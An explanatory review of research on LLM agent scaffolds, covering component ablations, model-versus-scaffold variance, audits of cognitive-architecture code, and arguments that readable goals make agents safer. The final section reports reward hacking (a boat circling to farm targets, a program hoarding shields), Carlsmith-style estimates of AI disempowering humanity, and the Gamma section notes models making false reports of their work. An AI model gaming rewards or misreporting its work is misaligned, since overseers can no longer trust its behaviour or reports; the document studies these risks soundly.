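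### Thirty-two versions of one agent

The agent has up to four steps to answer a question. Each component is a paragraph in its prompt:

| Component | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Tool use | How to search, look up a keyword and submit an answer |
| Planning | Before each action, work out what is missing and how best to find it |
| Memory | Keep track of confirmed facts, past searches and gaps |
| Structured reasoning | Write down the evidence, the gap, the reasoning and the next step |
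| Reflection | After each result, ask whether it helped and whether to search differently or submit |

The memory component therefore has no store behind it, and reflection brings neither outside feedback nor a fresh attempt.

Liu ran most of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, using 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The main HotpotQA comparisons used ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. The F1 score for HotpotQA ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

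| Components | HotpotQA, F1 over ten seeds | GSM8K, accuracy in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.233 | 0.22 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.193 | 0.33 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 | 0.43 |
| Everything except memory | 0.170 | – |
| Everything except planning | – | 0.42 |
| Everything | 0.177 | 0.24 |

On HotpotQA, tools alone beat the full set in eight of the ten seeds (p = 0.023). Liu calls this a 32% gap, which is the difference of 0.056 divided by the lower score. Reflection was the only single addition to the tools that clearly lowered the score. Adding only memory, planning or structured reasoning lowered it by at most 0.018, which could be chance.

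On GSM8K, the best agent had three components and scored 0.43, against 0.24 for the full set (p = 0.010). Liu attributes the difference to planning and memory, but the table suggests that planning accounts for most of it. Adding memory to the best three components lowered the score by 0.01, and adding planning as well lowered it by another 0.18.

The Shapley values, which average each component's contribution over every order of adding them, give a similar ranking:

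| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

These values come from a single seed. For planning on HotpotQA, the 95% interval runs from −0.055 to −0.003, so it only just excludes zero.

### What the tools include

Tool use leads partly because agents without tools lacked the submit command. On HotpotQA, the 16 agents without tools averaged 0.043. On GSM8K, the five Shapley values add up to 0.24, the full agent's entire score, so the agent with no components must have scored zero. That zero can't reflect the model's mathematical ability, since even GPT-3.5 solved most such problems in the self-correction tests. To measure how much searching helps, an experimenter would have to give every agent the submit command and vary only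 the search tools.

Liu's abstract also misnames the components in a three-way synergy. It lists tool use, self-reflection and retrieval, but the agent has no retrieval component. The prompt templates in the appendix show that SR stands for structured reasoning and R for reflection. The reported synergy is therefore between tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, and it comes from one seed.

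### Simple sums and apparent interactions

The model that best fits the paper's HotpotQA data has no interactions between components, even though the paper's main theme is that components interfere with one another. The model predicts an agent's score by adding a fixed amount for each component present, and it accounts for 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding a term for every pair of components made predictions of left-out combinations worse.

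Whether an agent has tools accounts for 86% of the variation in Liu's published scores. Among the 16 agents with tools, the separate effects of the other four components account for only about 37% of the variation. The rest could come from interactions between components, but much of it could also be noise, because the standard deviation of those 16 agents' scores is about 0.04, roughly as much as one combination's score varied between seeds.

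In the original run, adding reflection to an agent with planning, tools and structured reasoning raised its score from 0.147 to 0.254. Averaged over ten seeds, the same addition lowered the score from 0.181 to 0.170, which suggests that noise played a large part in the original result.

Liu also warns developers against adding one component at a time and stopping when no addition helps, claiming that on GSM8K this method would never get past tools alone. The published scores contradict that claim. Adding reflection to the tools raises accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best score in the experiment.

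Wording may matter as much as the choice of components. When Liu rewrote the instructions in three styles, the ranking of the six combinations tested changed considerably, although tools alone beat the full set each time, by 3%, 20% and 13%. Reordering the paragraphs also had large effects. For the agent with planning and tools, the best order scored 62% higher than the worst.

The experiment doesn't show whether the extra paragraphs do harm because of their content or their length. Agents given meaningless padding scored between 0.02 and 0.03, about the same as agents without tools, so the padding had probably replaced the tool instructions. A better control would keep the tools and add the padding.

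### Working memories in longer tasks

Memory looks far more useful in *AgentSpec*, by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026). Their framework gives each part of an agent a fixed input and output format, so that one memory system can replace another without changes to the rest. They tested it mainly on DeliveryBench, where the agent works as a courier in a simulated city, with deadlines and limited supplies, and is scored on its hourly profit.

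A ReAct agent, which reasoned before each action, earned a profit of 8.54 with GPT-5 mini and a basic memory. Replacing the basic memory with MemoryBank raised this to 30.67. The same replacement raised the profit of an agent that planned first and then acted from 6.18 to 26.78. Each figure is an average of three runs.

MemoryBank stores summaries of past experience and more general insights. Memories that returned mostly raw observations helped these two agents only modestly. This is better evidence for written lessons than the memory experiments described earlier, although MemoryBank, like the better systems in those experiments, also keeps the original records.

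Chen and colleagues didn't match the designs for computation, and writing summaries takes extra computation. That alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because on another model, Qwen3.5-9B, designs that used similar numbers of tokens earned very different profits.

Reflection helped most where the combination of reasoning method and memory was weak. In one case, the agent repeatedly failed to pack an order until a reflection step led it to inspect the bag and correct its command. The larger gains for weak combinations may be partly statistical, because these combinations have more room to improve, and those that did badly over three runs would tend to do better in new runs anyway.

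Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on the delivery task in two ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded it for earnings. The other version did the same but had the model summarise its history every eight actions and use the summary in later decisions. They then added different memories to the trained models:

| Agent | Untrained | Ordinary training | Training with summaries |
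|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, basic memory | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| ReAct, MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| ReAct, OpenClaw's memory | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |
| ReAct, DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |

All three of the richer memories lowered profit after ordinary training but raised it after training with summaries. A model trained without summaries may not be able to use them, which would make an ablation's result depend on the model's training as well as on the module. The differences are only a few units, though, and the table gives no margins of error.

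### Why the two studies disagree

Liu's memory component is an instruction to keep track of things over four steps. The whole history is still in the prompt, so the instruction adds text but no information. A courier in DeliveryBench takes many more steps, and its memory supplies facts that it would otherwise lose. Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from this kind of loss. In one household task, an agent put a pillow in place, mistook it for the next one to move, and kept picking it up again.

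The comparisons also differ. Liu compared agents with and without each component, whereas the delivery results compare one kind of memory with another. Those results show that the kind of memory matters a great deal, but not how much an agent with no memory would earn.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, removed working modules from an agent on tasks of very different lengths. One module summarised old parts of the history when the prompt filled up. Another was a planning tool, which kept a list of finished and unfinished steps in every prompt. The longest tasks involved hospital administration in a web browser, such as resolving an insurance denial. These are the success rates on the browser tasks:

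| Version | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 44% | 18% |
| Without summaries | 5% | 1% |
| Without planning | 44% | 0% |

Planning made no difference to Qwen's success rate, but without it GPT-OSS-120B quit much sooner, and its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63. An explicit plan can evidently help a model keep working through a long task, but a four-step test is too short to show this. On the shorter tasks, removing planning changed neither model's score by more than four percentage points.

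The loss from removing summaries depends on whether the agent's history fits in the prompt. Wang and colleagues limited the prompt to 65,536 tokens so that the history would outgrow it. Without summaries, the history exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs, and the agent could not continue. When they tested commercial and open-source scaffolds with the models' full context windows, the scaffolds summarised the history in only 2–5% of runs.

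### Dividing credit between model and scaffold

Other researchers have asked how much of an agent's success comes from the base model and how much from the scaffold as a whole. Public leaderboards often can't show this, because the two contributions can't be separated when a company runs its own model only in its own scaffold.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, treated each agent as a person taking a test. The method gives every agent an ability and every task a difficulty, and splits the ability into parts:

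ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty of the task

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The pair effect is large when a scaffold suits one model much better than another. It also includes some noise and unrecorded differences, such as the use of a newer version of the same scaffold.

Bulut applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The last row below comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran five open models in each of five scaffolds, three times per task, and separated out the variation between repeated runs.

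| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 agents | 53% | 38% | 9% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 agents with enough overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 agents | 88% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Medical tasks, average of four kinds | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. The second row includes only models that appear in several scaffolds and scaffolds that contain several models, but its estimate of the scaffold's share is still imprecise, with an interval of 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench, where models and scaffolds overlap much more, the interval is 4% to 14%.

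These are shares of the differences between agents, not shares of their successes. Bulut estimates that if an agent has a 50% chance of solving a Terminal-Bench task, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise that chance to about 62%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 82%. Bulut also predicted the scores of agents left out of the analysis. For new pairings of known models and scaffolds on SWE-bench, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. This was no better than using the average score of the same model's other agents, which was off by 7.2 points.

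*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) seems to contradict this. It analysed the same SWE-bench data and found a gap of 37.6 points between the best and worst scaffolds, compared with 47.9 between the best and worst models. But a range depends only on the two extremes, so one poor scaffold can make it large. The analysis also estimated the effects of ten scaffolds and seven models from only 20 average scores, which leaves little information for checking the estimates.

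The scaffold shares reflect how much the sampled scaffolds differ, and nearly all of those scaffolds give the model tools and some way to manage a long history. A component that every scaffold includes adds nothing to the variation between them, even if agents need it. A small scaffold share therefore doesn't mean that a developer can safely remove a module.

Many of the differences between scaffolds also come simply from how often the agent delivers an answer. Wang and colleagues could check this on two of their four kinds of medical task. In nine of ten comparisons, scaffolds differed more in how often they produced an answer than in the quality of their answers to questions they had all answered. Liu's agents without a submit command are an extreme example of failing to deliver an answer.

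### Rankings that depend on the scaffold

The pair effect is small on average but can still determine which model ranks first. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, Claude beat GPT in the OpenHands scaffold but lost to it in three others, by up to 30 points.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how often this kind of problem is likely to arise. They used data from 22 benchmarks and a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1:

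reliability = lasting differences / (lasting differences + error)

Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents (each a particular model in a particular scaffold), but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models alone. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark had tried so few scaffolds. An ablation on one model is limited in a similar way, since a second model may respond differently to the same module, as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen did to planning.

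### Whether stronger models still gain

In Liu's experiment, extra components seemed to do less harm as models improved. These are the HotpotQA scores for three of the five models:

| Model | Tools only | Best combination | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten seeds | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one run | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one run | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

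Liu reports that the gap between the best combination and the full set narrows from 32% to 19% to almost nothing. For the 70B model, however, the best combination was chosen because it had the highest of 32 scores from a single run. Choosing it this way exaggerates its lead, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Tools alone did no better than the full set on that model, and adding reflection to the tools seemed to help, raising the score from 0.369 to 0.441.

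For Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight combinations tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra instructions neither helped nor hurt. (The paper also reports that adding memory lowered one combination's score by 5%, which is impossible within that range.) If this pattern holds, better models are less harmed by unnecessary instructions, but this doesn't show that they benefit from them.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the effect of model strength more directly. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The experiment compared a ReAct agent with one that wrote a plan before acting, and with one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. These are the gaps between the best and worst scaffold for three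 Claude models, leaving out attempts that failed because of a software fault:

| Model, weakest first | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. Opus answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are also strong models, gained little from that design.

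The division of roles doesn't account for all 28 points. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of the others' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The two planning designs had identical tools and improved Opus's results by about the same amount, so the rater may have contributed little. Counting the faulty attempts as wrong also halves the gap, to 14 points. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the written plan may have replaced thinking that these models normally do by themselves.

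*Gamma*, a robot memory that checks the model's reports against evidence, fits the original prediction better. According to *Gamma* (2026), the checks added 25.1 points with a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 14.8 points with a 9-billion-parameter model. Part of that difference came from other changes between the two versions. On the 13 tasks where the evidence came from identical software, the smaller model gained 17.8 points. Weaker models made more false reports, so the checks had more to correct.

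With the newest models, scaffolds often make little difference. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested eight new models on accounting tasks, both in a simple loop and in a scaffold that let them delegate work to other agents. The models scored 1.2 points higher on average with the delegation scaffold, but only 0.3 points higher when Grok 4.5, the one model that clearly gained, is excluded. Claude Fable 5 delegated work in 89% of its runs and scored 0.8 points lower than in the simple loop. In a much larger comparison, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that one simple agent matched or beat the published score for 61 of 66 model-benchmark pairs.

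These tests used whole scaffolds on tasks with a clear end, so they don't rule out a benefit from memory over weeks of work. Even strong models need some way to recover information that no longer fits in the prompt, but they may not manage that information well, as the earlier tests of self-revised lessons suggested.

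## How often does the software implement the theory it names?

If removing a module changes nothing, the theory behind it may not help the agent, or the module may never have implemented the theory. Ablation results don't show which explanation is correct, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often modules fail to implement their theories. The nearest evidence comes from two 2026 papers by the same team at Shenyang Institute of Technology. Chen and colleagues audited 25 modules in one agent and found that none influenced which step the agent ran next. In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues checked the documentation of 59 software projects and found that 25 of them referred to files that don't exist.

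### Four questions for each module

The audited agent is an open-source project that surrounds a language model with 25 named modules, including causal reasoning, theory of mind, self-awareness and a dopamine system. Its documentation presents these names as capabilities, so its developers can't say that they borrowed the theories only as templates. Chen and colleagues asked four questions about each module:

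1. What does the code compute?
2. Is that a real algorithm, a table of fixed rules, an ordinary shortcut under a new name, a placeholder, or a name without the operation that defines it?
3. Does the result reach any output?
4. What side effects does the code have?

For the third question, a result counted only if it could change the agent's answer or its next step.

Ten of the 25 modules are rule tables. The theory-of-mind module, for example, stores only the most recent belief. When the agent needs to work out what one person thinks another person thinks, the module returns 0.7 × 0.9^d, where d is the number of levels of "thinks that". The result is 0.63 for one level and about 0.57 for two, regardless of what the people believe. The self-awareness module detects hallucinations by counting keywords and sets its level of uncertainty at random.

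| What happens to the module's result | Modules |
|---|---|
| It reaches no output | 18 |
| It reaches the output only as decoration or unused data | 4 |
| The module discards its result or merely pretends that its actions succeeded | 2 |
| The module calls the language model but leaves out the seven results it has computed | 1 |

One of the decorative modules, "seven emotions", defines twelve emotions and can put the label "[FIRM]" in front of a text. It always receives the same input, a message that the last action succeeded.

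The count of 18 is based only on whether a module's results are used, which is half of what a faithful implementation requires. At least two of the 18 modules contain a real algorithm that isn't connected to the rest of the agent. The other seven modules aren't faithful implementations either, because none of the psychological quantities they compute affects what the agent does.

Four language model agents with read-only access to the code gave a verdict on each module, citing line numbers as evidence. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether a second set of auditors would agree. They ran experiments on 11 of the modules, including nine of the 18 whose results reach no output, and none contradicted the auditors. The verdicts on the other nine of those 18 rest on reading the code alone. Chen and colleagues don't name the project, and they release the audit log only on reasonable request, so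 readers can't easily check the line numbers.

### The global workspace test

The train agent can illustrate the three requirements of global workspace theory. Suppose its workspace holds one item, and one process offers "the 7:15 is cancelled" while another offers "the user likes window seats". Only one can enter (*competition*). The cancellation should win because of what it means for the trip (*sensitivity to content*), and the planner, the memory and the booking code should all receive it (*broadcast*).

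The audited workspace module collects material from other parts of the agent through four functions, each of which returns a constant regardless of what those parts contain. When Chen and colleagues gave those parts 200 different contents, the workspace produced the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, every time.

Without that sensitivity, there can't be real competition. Later code checks only whether each of the module's fixed importance values is at least 0.6, so items with values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 count as equally important. The code also fails to implement broadcast, because the result never changes the agent's answer or its next step.

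Varying the module's contents is more informative than an ablation because it shows that the agent never had a global workspace. Deleting the module would presumably leave the agent's answers unchanged, and a developer might conclude that a global workspace doesn't help agents.

Software can implement global workspace theory. Fan and Lan describe Global Workspace Agents, a research system with a limited working area. The system selects some content and broadcasts it, and specialised agents respond by writing proposals back. Unlike LIDA, an older architecture based on the same theory, it doesn't use the results of a broadcast to influence which content gets in later. Under Fan and Lan's test for imitations, a message bus, which passes messages between programs, isn't a global workspace unless its capacity is limited and the messages compete for it.

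Upreti and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require reading the code. If a task needs information from two sources, an agent that integrates them should do better with both than with either one alone. They treat such integration as behavioural evidence of a broadcast, but haven't yet run the test. Passing it might show that an agent integrates information, but not that it does so through a workspace as the theory describes, because a language model can also combine two sources by reading them in one prompt.

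### Five ways to fail

Chen and colleagues wrote down 61 predictions before running their experiments on the 11 modules and one more from a second system. Fifty-three held, five failed, and three had partial or ambiguous results. The team had already read the code and could often see what would happen, which makes the success rate less impressive. They acknowledge that the experiments mainly measured the size of faults that were already visible.

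They sorted the 12 tested modules into five classes:

| Class | Fault | Example | Prospects for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline defect | A real algorithm is cut off from the search or the output | Planner | Good, with two successful repairs |
| Algorithm defect | The algorithm exists but its mathematics is wrong | Dopamine system | Moderate, with one partial repair |
| Definitional absence | The operation that defines the theory is missing | Causal reasoning | Needs new code |
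| Silent side effect | The module disturbs unrelated parts of the agent | Holographic memory | Probably easy to contain |
| Unreachable, disconnected or given constants | The module never runs on real inputs | Global workspace | Mixed |

The dopamine module is meant to learn how much reward to expect in each situation. It uses temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the gap between the expected and actual outcome, a gap that dopamine neurons are thought to signal. The estimates should settle as the gap shrinks, but each update in this module multiplied an estimate by about 1.4, and in one experiment the values reached 10^232. When Chen and colleagues corrected the update, the estimates settled but were still worse than those of a textbook version. The situations the module learned about were also faulty, because they were only labels for past results and contained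 no information about what would happen next.

The causal reasoning module had a deeper problem. A causal reasoner has to distinguish causes from effects, predict what an intervention would change, and work out what would have happened otherwise. The module chose the direction of cause and effect from the sign of the correlation, which can't work because rain and umbrellas are positively correlated whichever one causes the other. It got the direction right exactly half the time, no better than chance. It predicted no further effects from any intervention, and it gave a probability of 0.7 for every question about what would have happened otherwise.

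Some examples fit more than one of the five classes, although Chen and colleagues describe the classes as mutually exclusive. The holographic memory is supposed to store items by binding them together with a particular vector operation, but its code doesn't contain that operation, so it belongs under definitional absence as well as side effects. The global workspace also lacks its defining operation, and Chen and colleagues call such modules definitional absence "in disguise". They count two of the 12 tested modules as lacking the operation that defines their theory, and adding these two brings the total to at least four. The classification affects what a developer should do next, because connecting the global workspace module to the output would only broadcast a constant.

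The holographic memory module doesn't work as a memory, but removing it could still change the agent's behaviour. Each time it stores something, it resets the random number generator that the whole program shares. This changes what other modules do, including one that picks the sign of its result at random.

### Repairs that improve performance

Chen and colleagues repaired two modules to check that their method could distinguish a broken mechanism from an absent one. One, the "least-action planner", is named after a principle in physics. In an example from its documentation, the planner should have reduced a complexity score from 12 to 5, but stopped at 7. One fault was that it compared a plan's accumulated cost with a limit on the number of steps.

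The original planner solved one of 36 test problems. After repairs to four faults it solved 23, and after a fifth repair it solved all 36. Chen and colleagues had predicted that the first round of repairs would be enough, and they report that they were wrong. They also wrote the test problems.

The planner's success rate on the test problems rose from 0.028 to 1.000, but the planner still doesn't use the principle it is named after. It finds plans with A*, a standard search algorithm. The term meant to represent "action" in the physical sense never influenced the search, and Chen and colleagues left that fault in place.

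The other repaired module, a "nine-state controller", identified a state and calculated how that state should change the output, then discarded the result. When Chen and colleagues connected the calculation to the output, the error fell by 52%, from 2.61 to 1.26. This reduction came from a single training run on a task designed to suit the mechanism. A different way of connecting the calculation slightly increased the error. Neither repair shows that the whole agent would perform better, because Chen and colleagues didn't evaluate its language model.

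### A calculation cut off from its own check

Chen and colleagues examined a second project, Aura, to see whether their classes applied elsewhere. Aura adds 41 modules based on theories of consciousness to a language model. Files exist for all 41. Unusually, the project also includes tests that could refute its own claims.

Chen and colleagues tested one module in depth. It implements integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts form an interdependent whole, and measures that degree with a number, φ (phi). To calculate φ, a program divides the system into two parts in every possible way and finds the division that loses the least information. Aura does this exactly for groups of eight variables, checking all 2^7 − 1 = 127 divisions.

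Even unrelated variables will seem slightly connected in a finite record, so φ needs a significance check. Aura's check shuffles the timeline of one part relative to the other. This destroys any real dependence between them, so any φ that remains should be due to chance. The check worked when Chen and colleagues ran it separately, giving pure noise an integration score of 0 and strongly connected variables scores between 0.84 and 0.91.

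Aura's running system never used the check. It gave pure noise a φ of 0.42 to 0.46 and labelled it integrated. The check looks up the variables' history in a table that covers only two of Aura's four groups. The group with the highest φ was missing from the table, so the system skipped the check without a warning and fell back on a rule that accepts any φ above zero.

Adding the missing table entry and allowing time for the extra calculation should fix this, although Chen and colleagues haven't tested the repair. They also ran Aura on a different kind of computer from the Apple machines it was written for. Another group might have the highest φ on an Apple machine, but the table would still lack the entry.

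Aura's module and the first project's global workspace both give scores that don't mean what their names suggest. Aura's score comes from a real calculation and seems to need only a small repair, while the workspace would need new code. This difference isn't visible from the outputs alone.

### The census of 59 projects

For the census, Chen and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for Python projects that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. They took the 60 with the most stars (users' bookmarks) and could scan 59. For each project, they collected every Python file mentioned in the top-level documentation and checked whether it existed:

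| Documentation | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions no Python files | 13 | 22% |
| Mentions only files that exist | 21 | 36% |
| Mentions at least one missing file | 25 | 42% |

In the median project with missing files, 8% of the files mentioned were missing, and in the worst, 79.5% were. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones, and projects that used more psychological vocabulary did no worse than the rest.

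The main hypothesis was that the gap between names and code is universal. Before collecting data, Chen and colleagues defined this to mean that at least half of the projects would have missing files and that the median share of missing files would be above zero. Whether the hypothesis passes depends on the 13 projects that mention no files:

- If they count as having no missing files, 25 of 59 projects have a gap (42%), the median is zero and the hypothesis fails.
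- If the census leaves them out, 25 of 46 have a gap (54%), the median is above zero and the hypothesis passes.

The original plan didn't say how to score projects that refer to no files. Chen and colleagues chose the first reading before they scored the results, and they report both. The first reading counts these projects as accurate, since they can't refer to a missing file. The second is better for measuring how often checkable documentation is wrong, but 54% is still far from universal.

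Chen and colleagues searched the full public history of each of the 25 projects to check whether developers had deleted the missing files and forgotten to update the documentation. Of the 186 missing files, 159 never appeared in that history. The researchers conclude that developers were describing planned modules as if they had already built them.

That is plausible for many of the files, but the count has some weaknesses. One project accounts for 66 of the 159, and without it the share that never existed falls from 85% to 78%. At least one project's public history contains only one saved version, so a file deleted before that version would wrongly appear never to have existed.

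Some of the missing "files" weren't meant to exist. In a check of 20 projects, Chen and colleagues found seven references that didn't point to the project's own code, including placeholders such as "your_code.py". Removing all seven from the count would still leave about 85% that had never existed. Other missing files were scripts that the instructions told users to run, so the total of 159 is not a count of missing mental faculties.

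Only one of the 59 projects, Aura, came with executable tests that could refute its claims. Aura is also the project from the audit. Its title contains the phrase "Sovereign Cognitive Architecture", which also appears in the self-description of the project with the highest share of missing files. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the two are the same project. If they are, the only project with such tests also has the highest share of missing files. This is possible because the audit looked for the files of the 41 modules, while the census counted every Python file mentioned in the main documentation.

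### What a missing file can show

The census measures whether outsiders can find the code to check, and Chen and colleagues present it mainly in those terms. A missing file is a documentation error, and it is little evidence of whether a project's existing code follows a theory. The 18 modules in the audit whose results were never used all had code, so a check for missing files would have passed them. A project with a faithful global workspace could still have a wrong file name in its instructions.

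The census also didn't require projects to use a language model, although its title describes all 59 as "LLM systems". The search terms were "cognitive architecture" and the matching GitHub topic. Other rules excluded tutorials, copies of projects, and projects with fewer than three stars. Some of the 59 may therefore be robotics projects or older kinds of cognitive architecture.

This weakens the comparison with five classic architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, none of which had missing files. With three classic architectures, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.109), and it remained inconclusive after Chen and colleagues added two more (p = 0.059). They also counted a classic architecture as having no missing files if its documentation mentioned no files at all. The comparison doesn't show that the arrival of language models made documentation less reliable.

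Ordinary software has similar problems. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, found that 28.9% of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had documentation that mentioned deleted code. Seven of the 59 projects in the census (12%) also had documentation that mentioned deleted code. The figures aren't directly comparable because Tan and colleagues also looked for functions and variables, which gave them many more chances to find an error. Nobody has measured how often ordinary projects describe files that never existed, so it isn't clear that cognitive architectures are unusual.

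### Published research systems

Chen and colleagues chose one project for the audit because its documentation made strong claims, and they don't present it as a random sample. The census covers more projects but doesn't examine what their code does. Neither study estimates how often the agents in research papers implement the theories they name, and most of the ablation evidence comes from those agents.

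Fan and Lan come closest to examining such systems. These are some of the best modern counterparts they found for older mechanisms, with their grades on the scale from D0 (only a shared label) to D4:

| Older mechanism | Modern counterpart | Grade | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace (LIDA) | Global Workspace Agents | D3 | Learning which content to admit |
| Persistent intentions (BDI) | BDI programs with a language model inside | D3 | General rules for reconsidering, suspending or handing over an intention |
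| Memory activation (ACT-R) | Systems that learn what to store and retrieve | D4 | One rule linking ease of recall, retrieval time and usefulness |
| Learning from an impasse (Soar) | Reflexion and AgentHER, which learn from failed attempts | D4 | A new rule that records the conditions in which the solution works |
| Control of one's own reasoning (MIDCA) | Programs that search for better agent designs | D4 | Switching methods during a task |

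These grades show that researchers have built working versions of many individual mechanisms but fewer complete combinations. Fan and Lan identified six combinations from the older architectures and found only one fully implemented in a modern system, GraSP. GraSP decides how far to trust a learned skill, checks each step, repairs errors and makes a new plan if the repairs fail.

The grades can't show how common such mechanisms are, because Fan and Lan looked for the deepest example of each and included a system only if its paper described a stored state and how that state affects control or learning. Systems with only a psychological label were therefore unlikely to be included. The grades are also provisional because only one person assigned them. Reflexion's D4, for example, is debatable. Under Fan and Lan's rules, storing text earns that grade only if the agent's way of making decisions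 also changes, and Reflexion works by putting written lessons into the next prompt.

*The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, examines how researchers cite psychology but not what their code does. It covers 3,962 papers on language models from leading conferences and one journal, of which 1,006, about a quarter, cite psychology. These citations often have nothing to do with borrowing a theory. For example, three of the ten most-cited psychology papers describe statistical measures, such as how closely two raters agree.

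Jiang and colleagues looked closely at papers that cite work on theory of mind and describe four common errors:

- **Overgeneralising a concept.** Some researchers treat a test of what Sally believes as equivalent to a test of what Sally believes about Anne's beliefs, although psychologists distinguish the two.
- **Citing only famous studies.** A less famous study of how the ability develops in stages might fit the research question better.
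- **Misreporting findings.** Some papers use evidence about brain activity to support claims about social behaviour, or leave out a study's limitations.
- **Relying on second-hand accounts.** An early misunderstanding can spread when later researchers cite other AI papers instead of the original psychology.

They don't report how often each error occurs. Readers also can't tell from a citation's accuracy alone whether the program works as the theory describes.

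Some research systems share faults with the audited project. Mosaic-Agent's "metacognition" classifies puzzles instead of monitoring the agent's thinking, and a line headed "intention" in a prompt has no rule for when to keep or drop the intention. Other systems, such as NatBDI, implement much of the theory they name. These examples are not enough to tell which kind is more common.

A useful estimate would need a random sample of published agents. Psychologists could specify each theory's defining operation in advance. Two people could then check the code independently and test whether changing the module's inputs or results changes what the agent does. About 100 agents would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that implement the theory they name. This seems feasible, since Chen and colleagues say they audited 25 modules and tested a selected few in about an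 afternoon.

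## Why might a psychological scaffold improve alignment?

Most experiments so far have measured how well agents perform, so claims that scaffolding makes them better aligned need separate arguments. Most of these arguments date from 2023, when AutoGPT and similar programs first ran language models in a loop to pursue a user's goal. Proponents argued that people could read and correct such an agent's goals, that a second model could review its plans, and that building ability out of understandable steps is safer than training it into one large model. Each argument rests on a premise that experimenters can test.

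### Goals in plain language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), makes the most ambitious case for readable goals. It starts from a problem with reinforcement learning, in which developers have to express a goal as a numerical reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to circle in a lagoon and keep hitting the same ones instead of finishing the race. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. Another program learned to collect apples while using shields against monsters, and it kept collecting shields in a world without monsters.

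The goal of a language model agent can be a sentence, such as "finish the race". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the example of the Smallville characters, whose beliefs, desires and plans exist as text. Someone can find out why an agent chose the 7:15 train by reading its plan, and change its goal by editing a line. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that this works even if the agent has no real beliefs, as long as it behaves as if it did.

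They also put a number on the benefit. They begin with Joseph Carlsmith's estimates of the risk that people catastrophically lose control of artificial general intelligence, supposing that someone builds it:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The four factors are the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents greatly reduce the first and third factors and moderately reduce the second, cutting the overall probability of catastrophe roughly tenfold. For comparison, halving all three would cut it eightfold. These figures are judgements, and no experiment supports them.

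The argument holds only if the written goal steers the agent. A base model also has tendencies from its training, such as Isabella's readiness to agree in Smallville, and it may ignore its prompt, as Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the belief graph in Hanabi. Editing a line that the model ignores does not correct its behavior, and some modules never influence the action.

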